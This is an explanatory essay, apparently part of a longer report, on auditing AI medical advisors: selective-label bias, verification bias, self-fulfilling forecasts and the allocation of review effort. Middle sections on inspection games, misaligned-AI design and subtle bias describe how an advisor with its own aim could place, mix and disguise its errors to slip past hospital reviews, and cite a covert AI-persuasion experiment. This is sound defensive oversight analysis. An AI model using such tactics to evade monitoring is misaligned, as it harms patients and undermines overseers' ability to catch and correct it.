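Training a model only on people whom doctors chose to test can also bias it, because results are missing for everyone else. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied AI models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Three models, trained on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization (an invasive examination of the heart's arteries), predicted who would then need a stent or bypass surgery.

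The researchers measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had had catheterization. Among patients who had had neither catheterization nor a stress test, their AUCs for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, meaning they tended to rank lower-risk patients above higher-risk ones.

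This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. They may send a patient for catheterization because of a worrying ECG alone, but they usually send a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a bad blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of illness, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat it as one, even though a normal ECG is mostly a sign of health among untested patients.

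Another model was trained to recognize unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart that may leave the ECG unchanged. It ranked the risk of untested patients backwards. Of those it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those it scored highest. Models trained on kinds of heart attack that are more visible on an ECG ranked risk in the right direction, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71.

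Schubert and colleagues had to use a different outcome for untested patients because nobody had examined their arteries. Some of these patients' cardiac events had nothing to do with a missed diagnosis, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy. But the ranking also reversed in a simulation with a single outcome, even for a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients. The reversal involved no random error or bad intention. The researchers suggest that a similar problem could arise in mammography with lobular cancers, which doctors sometimes find by other means.

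### Testing some of the people who were cleared

The most direct remedy is to test a random sample of the people the advisor cleared. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example of how this works and what problems it can have.

A clinic screens 500 people with a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of those have cancer. The clinic knows of 55 people with cancer, and the scan flagged 50 of them, so the scan's sensitivity seems to be 91%.

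But one in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer. If that holds for all 400, there are 50 cancers among them. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, and its real sensitivity is about 57%.

The calculation works only if the 40 people are typical of the 400. If doctors sent them for a biopsy because of a suspicious lump, cancer will be more common among them than among the rest, and the correction will go too far. Choosing them at random avoids this.

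Random choice still leaves the problem of small numbers. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if only two of the 40 had cancer, and 87% if only one did. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have brought it down to 70%.

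The problem is worse when the disease is rare. In the example of 10,000 people, the lean raises the share of cleared people who are ill from 0.11% to 0.21%. If the clinic tests 500 cleared people at random, it will find about one ill person on average with the lean and about half as many without it. The clinic would need to test roughly 11,000 cleared people to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean, which is more than it has.

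A clinic can find a small lean more easily if it knows which scores to check. If the recall threshold is 40 and the advisor scores some tumours up to 3 points too low, it can wrongly clear only women whose accurate score was at least 40 but less than 43. Nearly all of them will score between 37 and 40, including the woman with the 38. Testing women at random within that range would find far more of the extra misses per test. To estimate the total number of misses, the clinic would also have to test some women with lower scores and give each of their results more weight, because each represents more untested women.

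A clinic wouldn't biopsy healthy women just to audit an advisor, so it would need a less invasive test, such as an MRI scan. It could also ask radiologists to reread the images without seeing the score, which costs less but can't find tumours that aren't visible in them. Or it could count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between routine screenings, but that would take longer.

*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for reading chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening, recommends that programmes validating such a system test either everyone or a weighted random sample of those it clears. For one project in the Philippines, for example, researchers estimated that a higher threshold would save 41.9% of laboratory tests instead of 24.9%, but miss 10.0% of cases instead of 4.4%. The true share of missed cases is unknown because most of the people the AI had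 cleared never had a laboratory test. In a survey in Lesotho, the estimated share of people with tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the researchers accounted for those without test results.

Another remedy is a randomised comparison, which doesn't require testing anyone who was cleared. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomises whether a human decision-maker gets AI advice. Large random groups contain about the same number of ill people, so if doctors with the advice find ten more cases than doctors without it, they will have missed about ten fewer. The MASAI trial used this design, which shows the difference in misses between the groups but not how many each group missed. For an AI that decides alone, the method gives only a range, which gets wider the more often the AI would have gone ahead where people held back.

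### Forecasts that come true

A hospital that learns every patient's outcome can still be misled if the advice helped cause that outcome. This is mainly a danger at the treatment stage, where doctors often use forecasts to decide whom to spare a treatment that seems futile. Some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer exist for this purpose.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms and prolong life. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that forecasts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only those with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get poor forecasts and lose their radiotherapy. But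 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients it was helping.

To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours. Suppose also that the model forecasts that patients with slow-growing tumours will be alive after six months and the others will not.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
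| --- | --- | --- |
| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct forecasts | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model becomes more accurate because of it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen quite generally. They assume two kinds of patient and an old policy that treated everyone or nobody. A new policy that treats only patients with the better forecast changes the treatment of just one group. If the old policy treated everyone, the group with the poor forecast loses treatment. If the treatment was helping them, their results get worse, which widens the gap between the two groups and raises the AUC. The paper's 2023 preprint works through all six possible cases, in which either group's treatment changes and its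 results improve, worsen or stay the same. The AUC falls only if the treatment harms the group whose treatment changed.

The reverse mistake is also possible. If a hospital instead gives a new treatment to the patients with the worst forecast, and the treatment works, the gap between their outcomes and other patients' narrows and the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

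Comparing the forecast percentages with the results would reveal more. If the model had learned that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months, the hospital would notice that only 20% now do. The researchers prove that a model whose percentages are right both before and after the hospital starts using it can't have changed anyone's chances. But when forecasts drift from results, the usual response is to retrain the model on recent patients. The new model would learn that 20% survive, which would give the hospital even more reason to withhold the treatment.

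Comparing forecasts with outcomes can fail to reveal a biased advisor. Suppose the advisor is too pessimistic from the start and forecasts 20% survival for patients of whom 40% would survive with treatment. Doctors withhold the treatment because of the forecast, and 20% survive, just as the advisor predicted. A hospital that first checked the advisor after putting it into use would find no bias.

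*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might reserve the machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model might predict a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Without the machine, their survival could get worse, and nobody would find out if the technology improved enough to save some of them.

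Sometimes the forecast was right and the patient would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these cases are also a problem, even though the forecast didn't change the outcome. The death seems to confirm the forecast, but it doesn't show what the treatment would have done.

The mathematical result comes from a deliberately simple model without patient data. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that forecasts could be both harmful and self-fulfilling when treatment effects were of ordinary size, but nobody has counted how many hospitals use such forecasts. The researchers recommend giving the forecasts to a random subset of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Ruling out a small harm this way would take even more patients than the Kenyan trial of AI Consult had.

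## How does the answer change if the errors are aimed rather than random?

The catch rates in earlier sections mostly describe honest mistakes, which occur wherever people happen to slip or data happen to be wrong. In the Boston hospitals, staff caught 48% of doctors' ordering errors overall, but only 28% of those that were neither wrong doses nor known allergies. If an advisor caused only errors of this harder-to-catch kind, a hospital relying on the 48% figure would overestimate how many its staff would catch.

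An advisor with its own aim, such as keeping recall numbers down, could concentrate its errors where checks are weakest. It wouldn't necessarily need a plan, because if developers correct every bad habit they notice in training, only the ones they miss will survive. Nobody seems to have caught a medical advisor doing this, so the argument is mostly theoretical. The nearest real case is Practice Fusion, in which people, rather than the software itself, aimed the errors.

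Terrorism analysts face the same problem. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise colleagues who estimate the risk of an attack as they would the risk of an equipment failure. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can study the defences before striking. In one of their examples, an attacker can strike target A, with a 30% chance of success, or target B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is unprotected, 200,000 if the defender has protected both targets lightly, and 100,000 if the defender has protected that target heavily.

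The best defence depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't, protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000. If the attacker can learn very little, protecting only B is the better choice. An advisor that has read every record may know better than its overseer which cases nobody will look at again.

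Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare random risks with risks from an opponent more generally. A defender facing random risks should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while one facing an opponent should spread them to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Both policies differ from the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

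### A two-stage inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules they have a reason to break. Game theorists developed these models in the 1960s to study arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a hospital can review either the diagnosis or the treatment for each patient, but not both. A review always finds an error at the stage it covers. A patient loses six months of healthy life to a missed diagnosis error and three months to a missed treatment error. In the hospital's records, 20% of errors are in diagnosis and 80% are in treatment. The advisor knows how often the hospital reviews each stage, but not which review a particular patient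 will get.

If the hospital reviews the diagnosis for a share q of patients and the treatment for the rest, the average cost of an error is:

error in diagnosis: 6 × (1 − q)

error in treatment: 3 × q

If errors occur at the rates in the records, the average loss in months is 0.2 × 6(1 − q) + 0.8 × 3q = 1.2 + 1.2q. This is lowest when q is 0, so the hospital should spend all its reviews on treatment, the stage with the worse record. But an advisor that aims its errors would then put them all in diagnosis, where each would cause a loss of six months. The hospital can prevent this by making errors equally harmful at both stages. Setting 6(1 − q) equal to 3q gives q = 2/3, and the loss from an error is then two months wherever the advisor puts it.

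| Reviewing plan | Months lost per error, errors as in the records | Months lost per error, errors aimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reviews on treatment | 1.2 | 6 |
| All reviews on diagnosis | 2.4 | 3 |
| Two-thirds on diagnosis, one-third on treatment | 2.0 | 2 |

With the even plan, the hospital loses an extra 0.8 months per error if the errors are random and saves four months if they are aimed. In this example, the plan is worth using if the chance of aimed errors is more than one in six. Below that, the hospital does best by following its records.

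The records become less informative when the advisor responds to the reviews. An advisor that always erred at one stage would soon attract all the reviews, so it has to vary its errors too. Its best mix here is a third of its errors in diagnosis and two-thirds in treatment. Of 90 errors, 30 are in diagnosis and 60 in treatment, and reviews find 20 at each stage. An overseer who counted only the errors found would conclude that the two stages were equally error-prone.

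Aimed errors also change how the hospital should respond to a weak check. Suppose reviews of the diagnosis find only half the errors there. If the errors are honest mistakes, this is one more reason to use the reviews on treatment. But if they are aimed, the hospital has to use all its reviews on diagnosis just to reduce the harm there to three months, the same as for an unreviewed error in treatment.

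The hospital can publish the two-thirds figure as long as nobody can predict which patients it applies to. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) analyses the same kind of problem for air marshals on flights, where the defender commits to a random plan and the attacker sees the plan before choosing a target.

In many inspection games, the inspector can prevent violations as well as limit the damage. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) shows that a state will keep to a treaty if its expected loss from being caught exceeds its expected gain from cheating undetected. If the gain is twice the loss, inspections have to catch more than two-thirds of violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to repeated inspections. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

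Deterrence works only on someone who has something to lose. A company that sells biased software can lose money, as Practice Fusion's $145 million settlement shows. A hospital can threaten to withdraw an AI advisor, but the threat changes the advice only if the system anticipates withdrawal and acts to avoid it, which a system that merely learned to give biased advice won't do.

It is sometimes better to review one randomly chosen stage thoroughly than to spread reviews evenly. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about an inspector who watches two parties. The inspector should divide the time between them if the first hours of inspection find the most, but should pick one at random and inspect it thoroughly if an inspection finds little until it is nearly complete. The same reasoning would apply to two stages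 of care if a reviewer had to read a patient's whole record before noticing anything wrong.

### Limiting what the AI knows and how many it treats

There are other defences besides reviewing cases. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI decide which patients to treat but doesn't know whether the AI is aligned. An aligned AI tries to do as much good as possible, and a misaligned one as much harm. Treating a patient scores +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients.

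Comparing the AI's claims with that known share isn't enough, as Fudenberg and Liang (2025) show in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients would benefit from treatment, and a test result happens to separate exactly those 400 from the other 600. A misaligned AI could report that none of the 400 would benefit and that two-thirds of the 600 would. The reported total is still 400, so the designer finds nothing wrong and treats 600 people whom the treatment doesn't help.

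In the 2026 version, the designer can fix how many patients in each group the AI treats, and can also limit how much the AI's information reveals about who will benefit, for example by withholding some test results or making them less precise. The paper's main example is a group in which 4/9 of patients would benefit, or 400 out of 900. The last column of the table is for a cautious designer, who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

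| Plan for 900 patients | Treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't use the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI with unlimited information | 400 | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| AI with limited information | 150 | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With unlimited information, an aligned AI finds all 400 patients who would benefit, and a misaligned one treats 400 who wouldn't. With the limited information, an AI can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but it can't pick out a group in which fewer than a third would. So of the 150 people a misaligned AI treats, at least 50 benefit and at most 100 don't, which limits the damage to 100 − 50 = 50. But an aligned AI now fails to treat 250 patients who would have benefited.

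Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available trade-offs between the two cases the risk-reward frontier. With unlimited information, it is a straight line from not using the AI to relying on it fully, and each point gained in the best case means losing a point in the worst case. Treating fewer patients only moves the designer along this line, but limiting the information improves the trade-off. In the example, the designer gains 150 points in the best case for a risk of 50, or three points for each one risked. Fixing the number of patients still matters, because a misaligned AI without that limit could treat all 500 who wouldn't benefit.

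The best limits on information are asymmetric because aligned and misaligned AIs need different information. Most patients in this group wouldn't benefit from treatment, so without an AI the designer would treat nobody, and the AI's job is to find exceptions. An aligned AI needs information about who will clearly benefit. Information about who clearly won't is more useful to a misaligned AI, so the designer withholds it. In a group where most patients benefit, the designer would otherwise treat everyone, and a misaligned AI does most harm by excluding those who need treatment most. The designer therefore limits information about clear benefit instead. Applied literally to the first group, this approach could mean hiding a patient's allergies from the AI, so someone else would have to check them.

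With several groups, the designer should rely on the AI first where about half the patients would benefit. The paper's second example has three age groups, with success rates of 4/9 for the youngest, 7/10 for the middle group and 1/10 for the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, they take the oldest group away from the AI first, then the middle one. The limits protect the oldest patients poorly because no limit can guarantee a success rate above the group's average, so a misaligned AI can always pick patients of whom 90% won't benefit. For any fixed limits, the frontier is a chain of straight segments with a corner wherever the designer hands another group to the AI. The full frontier is the outer edge of all such chains.

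The model omits most features of subtle misalignment. Its AI is either perfectly helpful or as harmful as possible, and Fudenberg and Liang name partial alignment as an open question. The designer decides once and never learns from results, no doctor can reject a recommendation, and the worst case combines the most harmful AI with the least favourable facts about the patients. The designer must also know how much a test result could reveal but not how it relates to the outcome, which may be hard to arrange in a hospital.

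Even without these simplifications, a screening advisor could probably still do harm by influencing which women a clinic recalls, because fixing the recall rate controls only how many are recalled.

### When a misaligned advisor is still worth using

People often take advice from others whose interests differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to do so with an AI. The answer depends on how well its values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which options it can reach that the user can't. They prove that someone willing to hand over any decision needs an AI with nearly perfect alignment. Handing over only one kind of decision can be worthwhile even when the alignment is clearly imperfect.

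In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one of the three wrong amounts before deciding for her, but compared with Alice, he underweights large gains and losses relative to small ones. If he rules out the $25, he opens the box, although the other three amounts average −$25 and Alice would leave it closed. Across all the amounts he might rule out, his decisions still gain her about $23 on average.

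Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should use Bob even if he charges $50. That doesn't follow, because their scoring method credits Bob for turning down boxes that look worse only because of his fee. In money alone, Alice would lose about $2 on average if she paid Bob only when he opened the box, and $27 if she paid him every time. He would be worth using at $20 a time. Their general point still holds, provided the loss from misalignment is smaller than the value of the better information.

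This calculation averages over the decisions the advisor will face. That average is a poor guide when the advisor aims its errors, so other economists plan for the worst case. In *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), an advisor tells the truth with a known probability and might otherwise say anything. The best response is to take moderate advice at face value and treat extreme advice as if it were less extreme. For instance, a doctor might accept any estimate of cancer risk between 3% and 40%, and treat an estimate of 95% as 40%.

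Dworczak and Smolin find that, for a yes-or-no question, the doctor should ignore the adviser if the chance that the adviser is honest is below one half. As that chance rises above one half, the doctor should trust a wider range of estimates, provided that every piece of information matters to the decision. When there are many possible answers, advice can be useful even if the chance of honesty is much lower, in some cases as low as one divided by the number of possible answers.

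Capping extreme advice does little to stop a subtle bias, since a score of 38 instead of 41 would fall well within any sensible range. The cap limits how far a single recommendation can move the doctor, which protects the patient less when a small move is enough to cross a threshold.

### Subtlety costs influence

An advisor that has to stay inconspicuous also loses some of its power. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 American voters, who used a specially built chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks, then had one conversation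 with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity explains only part of the difference between the covert and open effects. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were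 also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Some of their effect may have faded before it was measured, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards.

These results carry over to medicine only in part. A chatbot can argue about the economy only after someone mentions it, but a doctor may consult an advisor about every patient, and Penda's tool comments without being asked. The doctor also wants an answer to the very question on which the advisor is biased, so the bias can be in the answer itself rather than in an aside. And a doctor with an uncertain diagnosis has to decide something, while a voter with a settled opinion can simply ignore an argument. In Jabbour's experiment, a biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points over a few cases. In terms of exposure and attention, medical advice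 is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

The trade-off probably carries over. An advisor that scores tumours 3 points too low misses only those close to the threshold. If it scored them 20 points too low, it would miss many more, but radiologists would notice obvious tumours with low scores. So although doctors and later checks let more of a subtle advisor's errors through, it makes fewer of them. Suppose a subtle advisor is wrong in 2% of cases, doctors follow 80% of its errors, and later checks miss 70% of those. It harms 1.1% of patients. A cruder advisor that is wrong in 10% of cases harms 0.9% if doctors follow 30% of its errors and later checks miss 30% of those. Small changes in these invented numbers would reverse which advisor does more harm.

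Even the restrained chatbot's users rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial check on covert persuasion, but it would be weaker in a hospital, where doctors rarely choose the software. Their other suggestion is more useful there. Outsiders can look for a covert bias by giving different versions the same questions, because the bias has to show up in what the system writes.

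### One advisor at every stage

The inspection game treated the two stages as separate targets. If the same advisor serves both, its errors can also support each other.

Suppose a patient has pneumonia and the advisor suggests heart failure. A separate treatment advisor that read the X-ray and blood tests independently might propose an antibiotic, and the mismatch would give the doctor a reason to look again. If the same advisor also handled treatment, it would probably recommend heart failure drugs. The diagnosis, prescription and discharge summary would then all agree, and a doctor could easily mistake one piece of evidence for three.

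If two independent advisors are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 99% of the time when they agree. If one advisor answers the question twice, its agreement with itself adds no evidence, so the figure stays at 90%.

Honest errors can also agree in this way because the stages share information, as in the experiment where Yu and colleagues gave every agent the same false material. An advisor with an aim adds another cause, since it has a reason to pursue the same goal at treatment as at diagnosis. Its later advice will therefore tend to protect its earlier errors instead of exposing them.

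But when an error runs through two stages, reviewers can find it at either one. The hospital in the earlier example reviews the diagnosis for two-thirds of patients and the treatment for the rest. Suppose a careful review finds 60% of wrong diagnoses. If the treatment reviewers accept the diagnosis on file, the hospital finds 40% of these errors (2/3 × 60%), because only the diagnostic reviews can find them. If the treatment reviewers go back to the scans and test results, and are just as good at spotting a wrong diagnosis, the hospital finds 60% with no extra reviews, though the treatment reviews would take longer.

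Using advisors from different companies may help too. Fudenberg and Liang cite work by Collina and colleagues (2025) showing that competition among diverse misaligned AIs can produce results comparable to those of an aligned one. Diversity matters because two advisors that favoured the same drug manufacturer would agree about the prescription. If they favoured different manufacturers, they would disagree, and the doctor would at least see that there was a choice to make.

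## How should a fixed amount of oversight be divided among the stages?

A senior radiologist with ten hours a week for audits can't recheck everyone. She should spend each hour at the stage where it prevents the most expected harm. That isn't always the stage where a biased advisor does the most harm, because the damaging errors there may be so rare that a reviewer could work for days without finding one.

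The return on an hour of review is:

harm prevented per hour = p × d × u × L ÷ t

Here p is the share of reviewed cases that contain an adopted error, d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and t is the reviewer's time per case in hours. As before, u is the share of errors that later checks would miss, and L is the average loss from each. This formula omits N, the number of cases that receive the advice, which was in the earlier formula for total harm. A stage with ten times as many patients can do ten times as much harm without offering a better return on an hour of review.

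### Reviewing the 10,000 people

The figures in this example are illustrative. Each stage in turn has the 10-point bias against ill people. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors in whatever they read and fixes every error they catch. No one else could have caught those errors.

| What the reviewer checks | Cases | Minutes per case | Total hours | Errors present | Errors caught | Hours per error caught |
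| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone whom screening cleared | 8,930 | 2 | 298 | 20 | 14 | 21 |
| Everyone whom diagnosis cleared | 954 | 20 | 318 | 13.5 | 9.5 | 34 |
| Every treatment plan | 135 | 10 | 22.5 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| The riskiest 5% of those whom screening cleared | 447 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 2.1 |

With no checks, the bias did slightly more harm at screening than at diagnosis or treatment. But finding a screening error by rereading all the images takes more than eight times as long as finding a wrong treatment. The 20 missed people are among 8,910 healthy ones, so only about one image in 450 was misread, compared with almost one treatment plan in ten that was wrong. At diagnosis, one case in 70 contains an error, but each case takes ten times as long to review as a screening image.

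The last row shows how much choosing cases well can help. It assumes that a score independent of the advisor, perhaps based on age, family history and another company's model, ranks the cleared people by risk and puts half of the missed cases in the top 5%. Rereading only the images of that 5% takes 2.1 hours per case found. Some of the people found will still get a wrong diagnosis or treatment later, so each good outcome takes 2.4 hours, practically the same as for treatment.

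After that, each hour of review finds far fewer missed cases. The other ten are among nearly 8,500 people, and finding one of them takes about 40 hours. A hospital that suspected both screening and treatment could do both of the short reviews in under 40 hours, and should do them before rereading the rest of the images.

The conclusion depends heavily on the independent score. If it put only a quarter of the missed cases in the top 5%, finding each case would take 4.3 hours, and the treatment review would be clearly better. The two are equally efficient when the score puts about 42% of the missed cases in the top 5%. The advisor's own score, which the MASAI trial used to assign second readers, can't replace the independent score because it ranked these people too low.

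The direction of the bias matters too. Even without any bias, 49.5 of the 135 people with a diagnosis are healthy. Rechecking all 135 diagnoses at 20 minutes each would take 45 hours and catch about 35 of these false positives, or one every 1.3 hours. They are quick to find because they make up more than a third of a small set of diagnoses.

### Which cases to review

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose choosing which cases to review within a stage by multiplying the chance of an error by how fixable it is and how much it matters, then dividing by the cost of the review. They argue that a hospital that reviews the cases most likely to be wrong wastes time on errors the reviewer can't correct from the evidence at hand.

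A test of this used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk and ranking by review value both caught about as many wrong answers as possible. But about 102 of the answers picked by review value could be corrected from the source, compared with only about 43 of those picked by risk. The size of this gap partly reflects the test's design, because the type of error strongly influenced both the ranking and whether an answer counted as fixable.

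The test also shows that ranking answers by review value can miss subtle bias. In a typical run, this ranking caught 56 of the 60 answers with an altered number but none of the 60 that overstated the scope of a finding, and it left more severity-weighted harm unreviewed than ranking by risk did. A subtly biased advisor might overstate findings in this way, and a queue designed to fix as many errors as possible could put all of those answers at the bottom.

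A review also has no immediate value if it can't change what happens next. If a doctor will order a scan whether the chance of disease is 30% or 60%, a colleague who knows which is right adds nothing to that decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) turns this idea into a method for choosing cases. For each case, the method estimates how likely a radiologist's opinion is to change the action and how much that change would be worth.

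They tested it with an AI model, 500 chest X-rays and five radiologists. Each radiologist was judged against the majority vote of the other four. The table shows how much accuracy improved when a radiologist reviewed a fifth of the cases and both kinds of mistake counted equally.

| How the cases were chosen | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Radiologist's opinion most likely to improve the action | 16.4 |
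| Closest to the threshold for action | 14.4 |
| Radiologist expected to know most that the model didn't | 9.2 |
| At random | 7.6 |

Choosing the cases closest to the threshold is much simpler than the full method and achieved most of its gain. But the gain depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When a false alarm was counted as five times as bad as a missed case, the model had to give a disease a probability of at least five-sixths before acting on it. A radiologist's opinion rarely moved a case across that threshold, so every way of choosing cases gained almost nothing.

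Both of the better methods rely on the model's probabilities, which is a serious weakness if the model is biased. The woman with the score of 38 is close to the threshold of 40, so either method would probably pick her for review, but neither would have if the advisor had scored her at 12. In a simulated test, shifting the model's probabilities caused the full method to assign value to a review in about half of the cases where a review had none. Shah and colleagues recommend checking which groups of patients lose human review when a hospital uses such a method.

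*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a related risk of checking only some parts of a case. The unchecked parts depend on the AI alone, and AI errors tend to repeat from case to case in a way that one person's slips don't. This risk grows as the oversight budget shrinks. The paper recommends fully reviewing a random fraction of cases, regardless of how they rank, and asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the AI's reasoning. Random reviews can reveal a bias that the ranking wasn't designed to find.

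### Measuring errors takes a different split

An hour spent measuring how often an advisor is wrong may belong somewhere other than an hour spent catching its errors. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study how to divide human checks among tasks so as to estimate all of them as precisely as possible. Their starting point is a rule from survey statistics:

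number of checks ∝ √(importance × remaining uncertainty ÷ cost per check)

The square root appears because each additional check improves an estimate by less than the one before. A task with four times the uncertainty of another should therefore get only twice as many checks.

For the three complete piles in the example of 10,000 people, this rule would give about half of the reviewing time to screening, two-fifths to diagnosis and a tenth to treatment. This split assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes and the goal is to estimate the number of errors in each pile. Screening gets the most time because a small mistake in estimating its error rate, multiplied by 8,930 people, becomes a large mistake in the total. A hospital that only wanted to catch errors would start with treatment.

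In practice nobody knows the uncertainties beforehand, so Ye and colleagues designed a method that estimates them as it collects human answers. It matched the precision of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. A hospital that knows little about its advisor therefore probably loses little by starting with an even split, unless its stages differ greatly in importance or cost.

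### Inspection on a production line

Factories faced the problem of where to check long before hospitals using AI did. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic trade-off. Inspecting after every workstation finds defects before anyone puts more work into a faulty part, but it is expensive and slows production. Inspecting only the finished product is cheaper, but a defect from the first workstation may mean remaking the whole product.

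In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964), Lindsay and Bishop treated both the places and the amounts of inspection as variables. They showed that the cheapest plan inspects either every item or none at a given place. If parts are indistinguishable and one is worth inspecting, so is the next. But patients differ in ways the hospital can see, so reviewing only part of a pile can be best, as it was for the riskiest 5%. An all-or-none plan is also easy to predict, which is a drawback if an advisor aims its errors.

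Inspectors also make mistakes, which Eppen and Hurst allowed for in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). They found that the best policy at a workstation usually, but not always, has a single threshold, with inspection on one side and none on the other. Many later models still assume that inspectors are perfect, which Rezaei-Malek and colleagues call unrealistic.

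Much of this literature is about computation. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, found that comparing every possible plan becomes impractical beyond about 18 workstations, which allow 262,144 combinations. A clinic deciding whether to check each of three stages has only eight combinations to compare. The clinic's difficulty is estimating the inputs to that comparison, which a factory can estimate by measuring parts.

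### Early reviews in long AI workflows

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person should review an AI that builds something step by step, such as a report or a website. The work has T stages, and the person can review it K times, after stages s₁ to s_K. The best schedule minimises this total loss:

J = E[ Σ (wₜ − Zₜ)² ] + Σ c(sₖ)

The first sum runs over all the stages. In it, wₜ is the final version of what the AI produced at stage t, Zₜ is what the person wanted at that stage, and E is the expected value. The second sum adds up the cost of each review, c(sₖ).

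The main result is that the gaps between reviews should never shrink. It rests on three assumptions. First, the AI's error grows with the number of stages since the last review, at the same rate wherever that review took place. Second, each review reduces the errors in the work done since the previous review by a fixed fraction. Third, later reviews take more effort because the person has to read everything produced so far.

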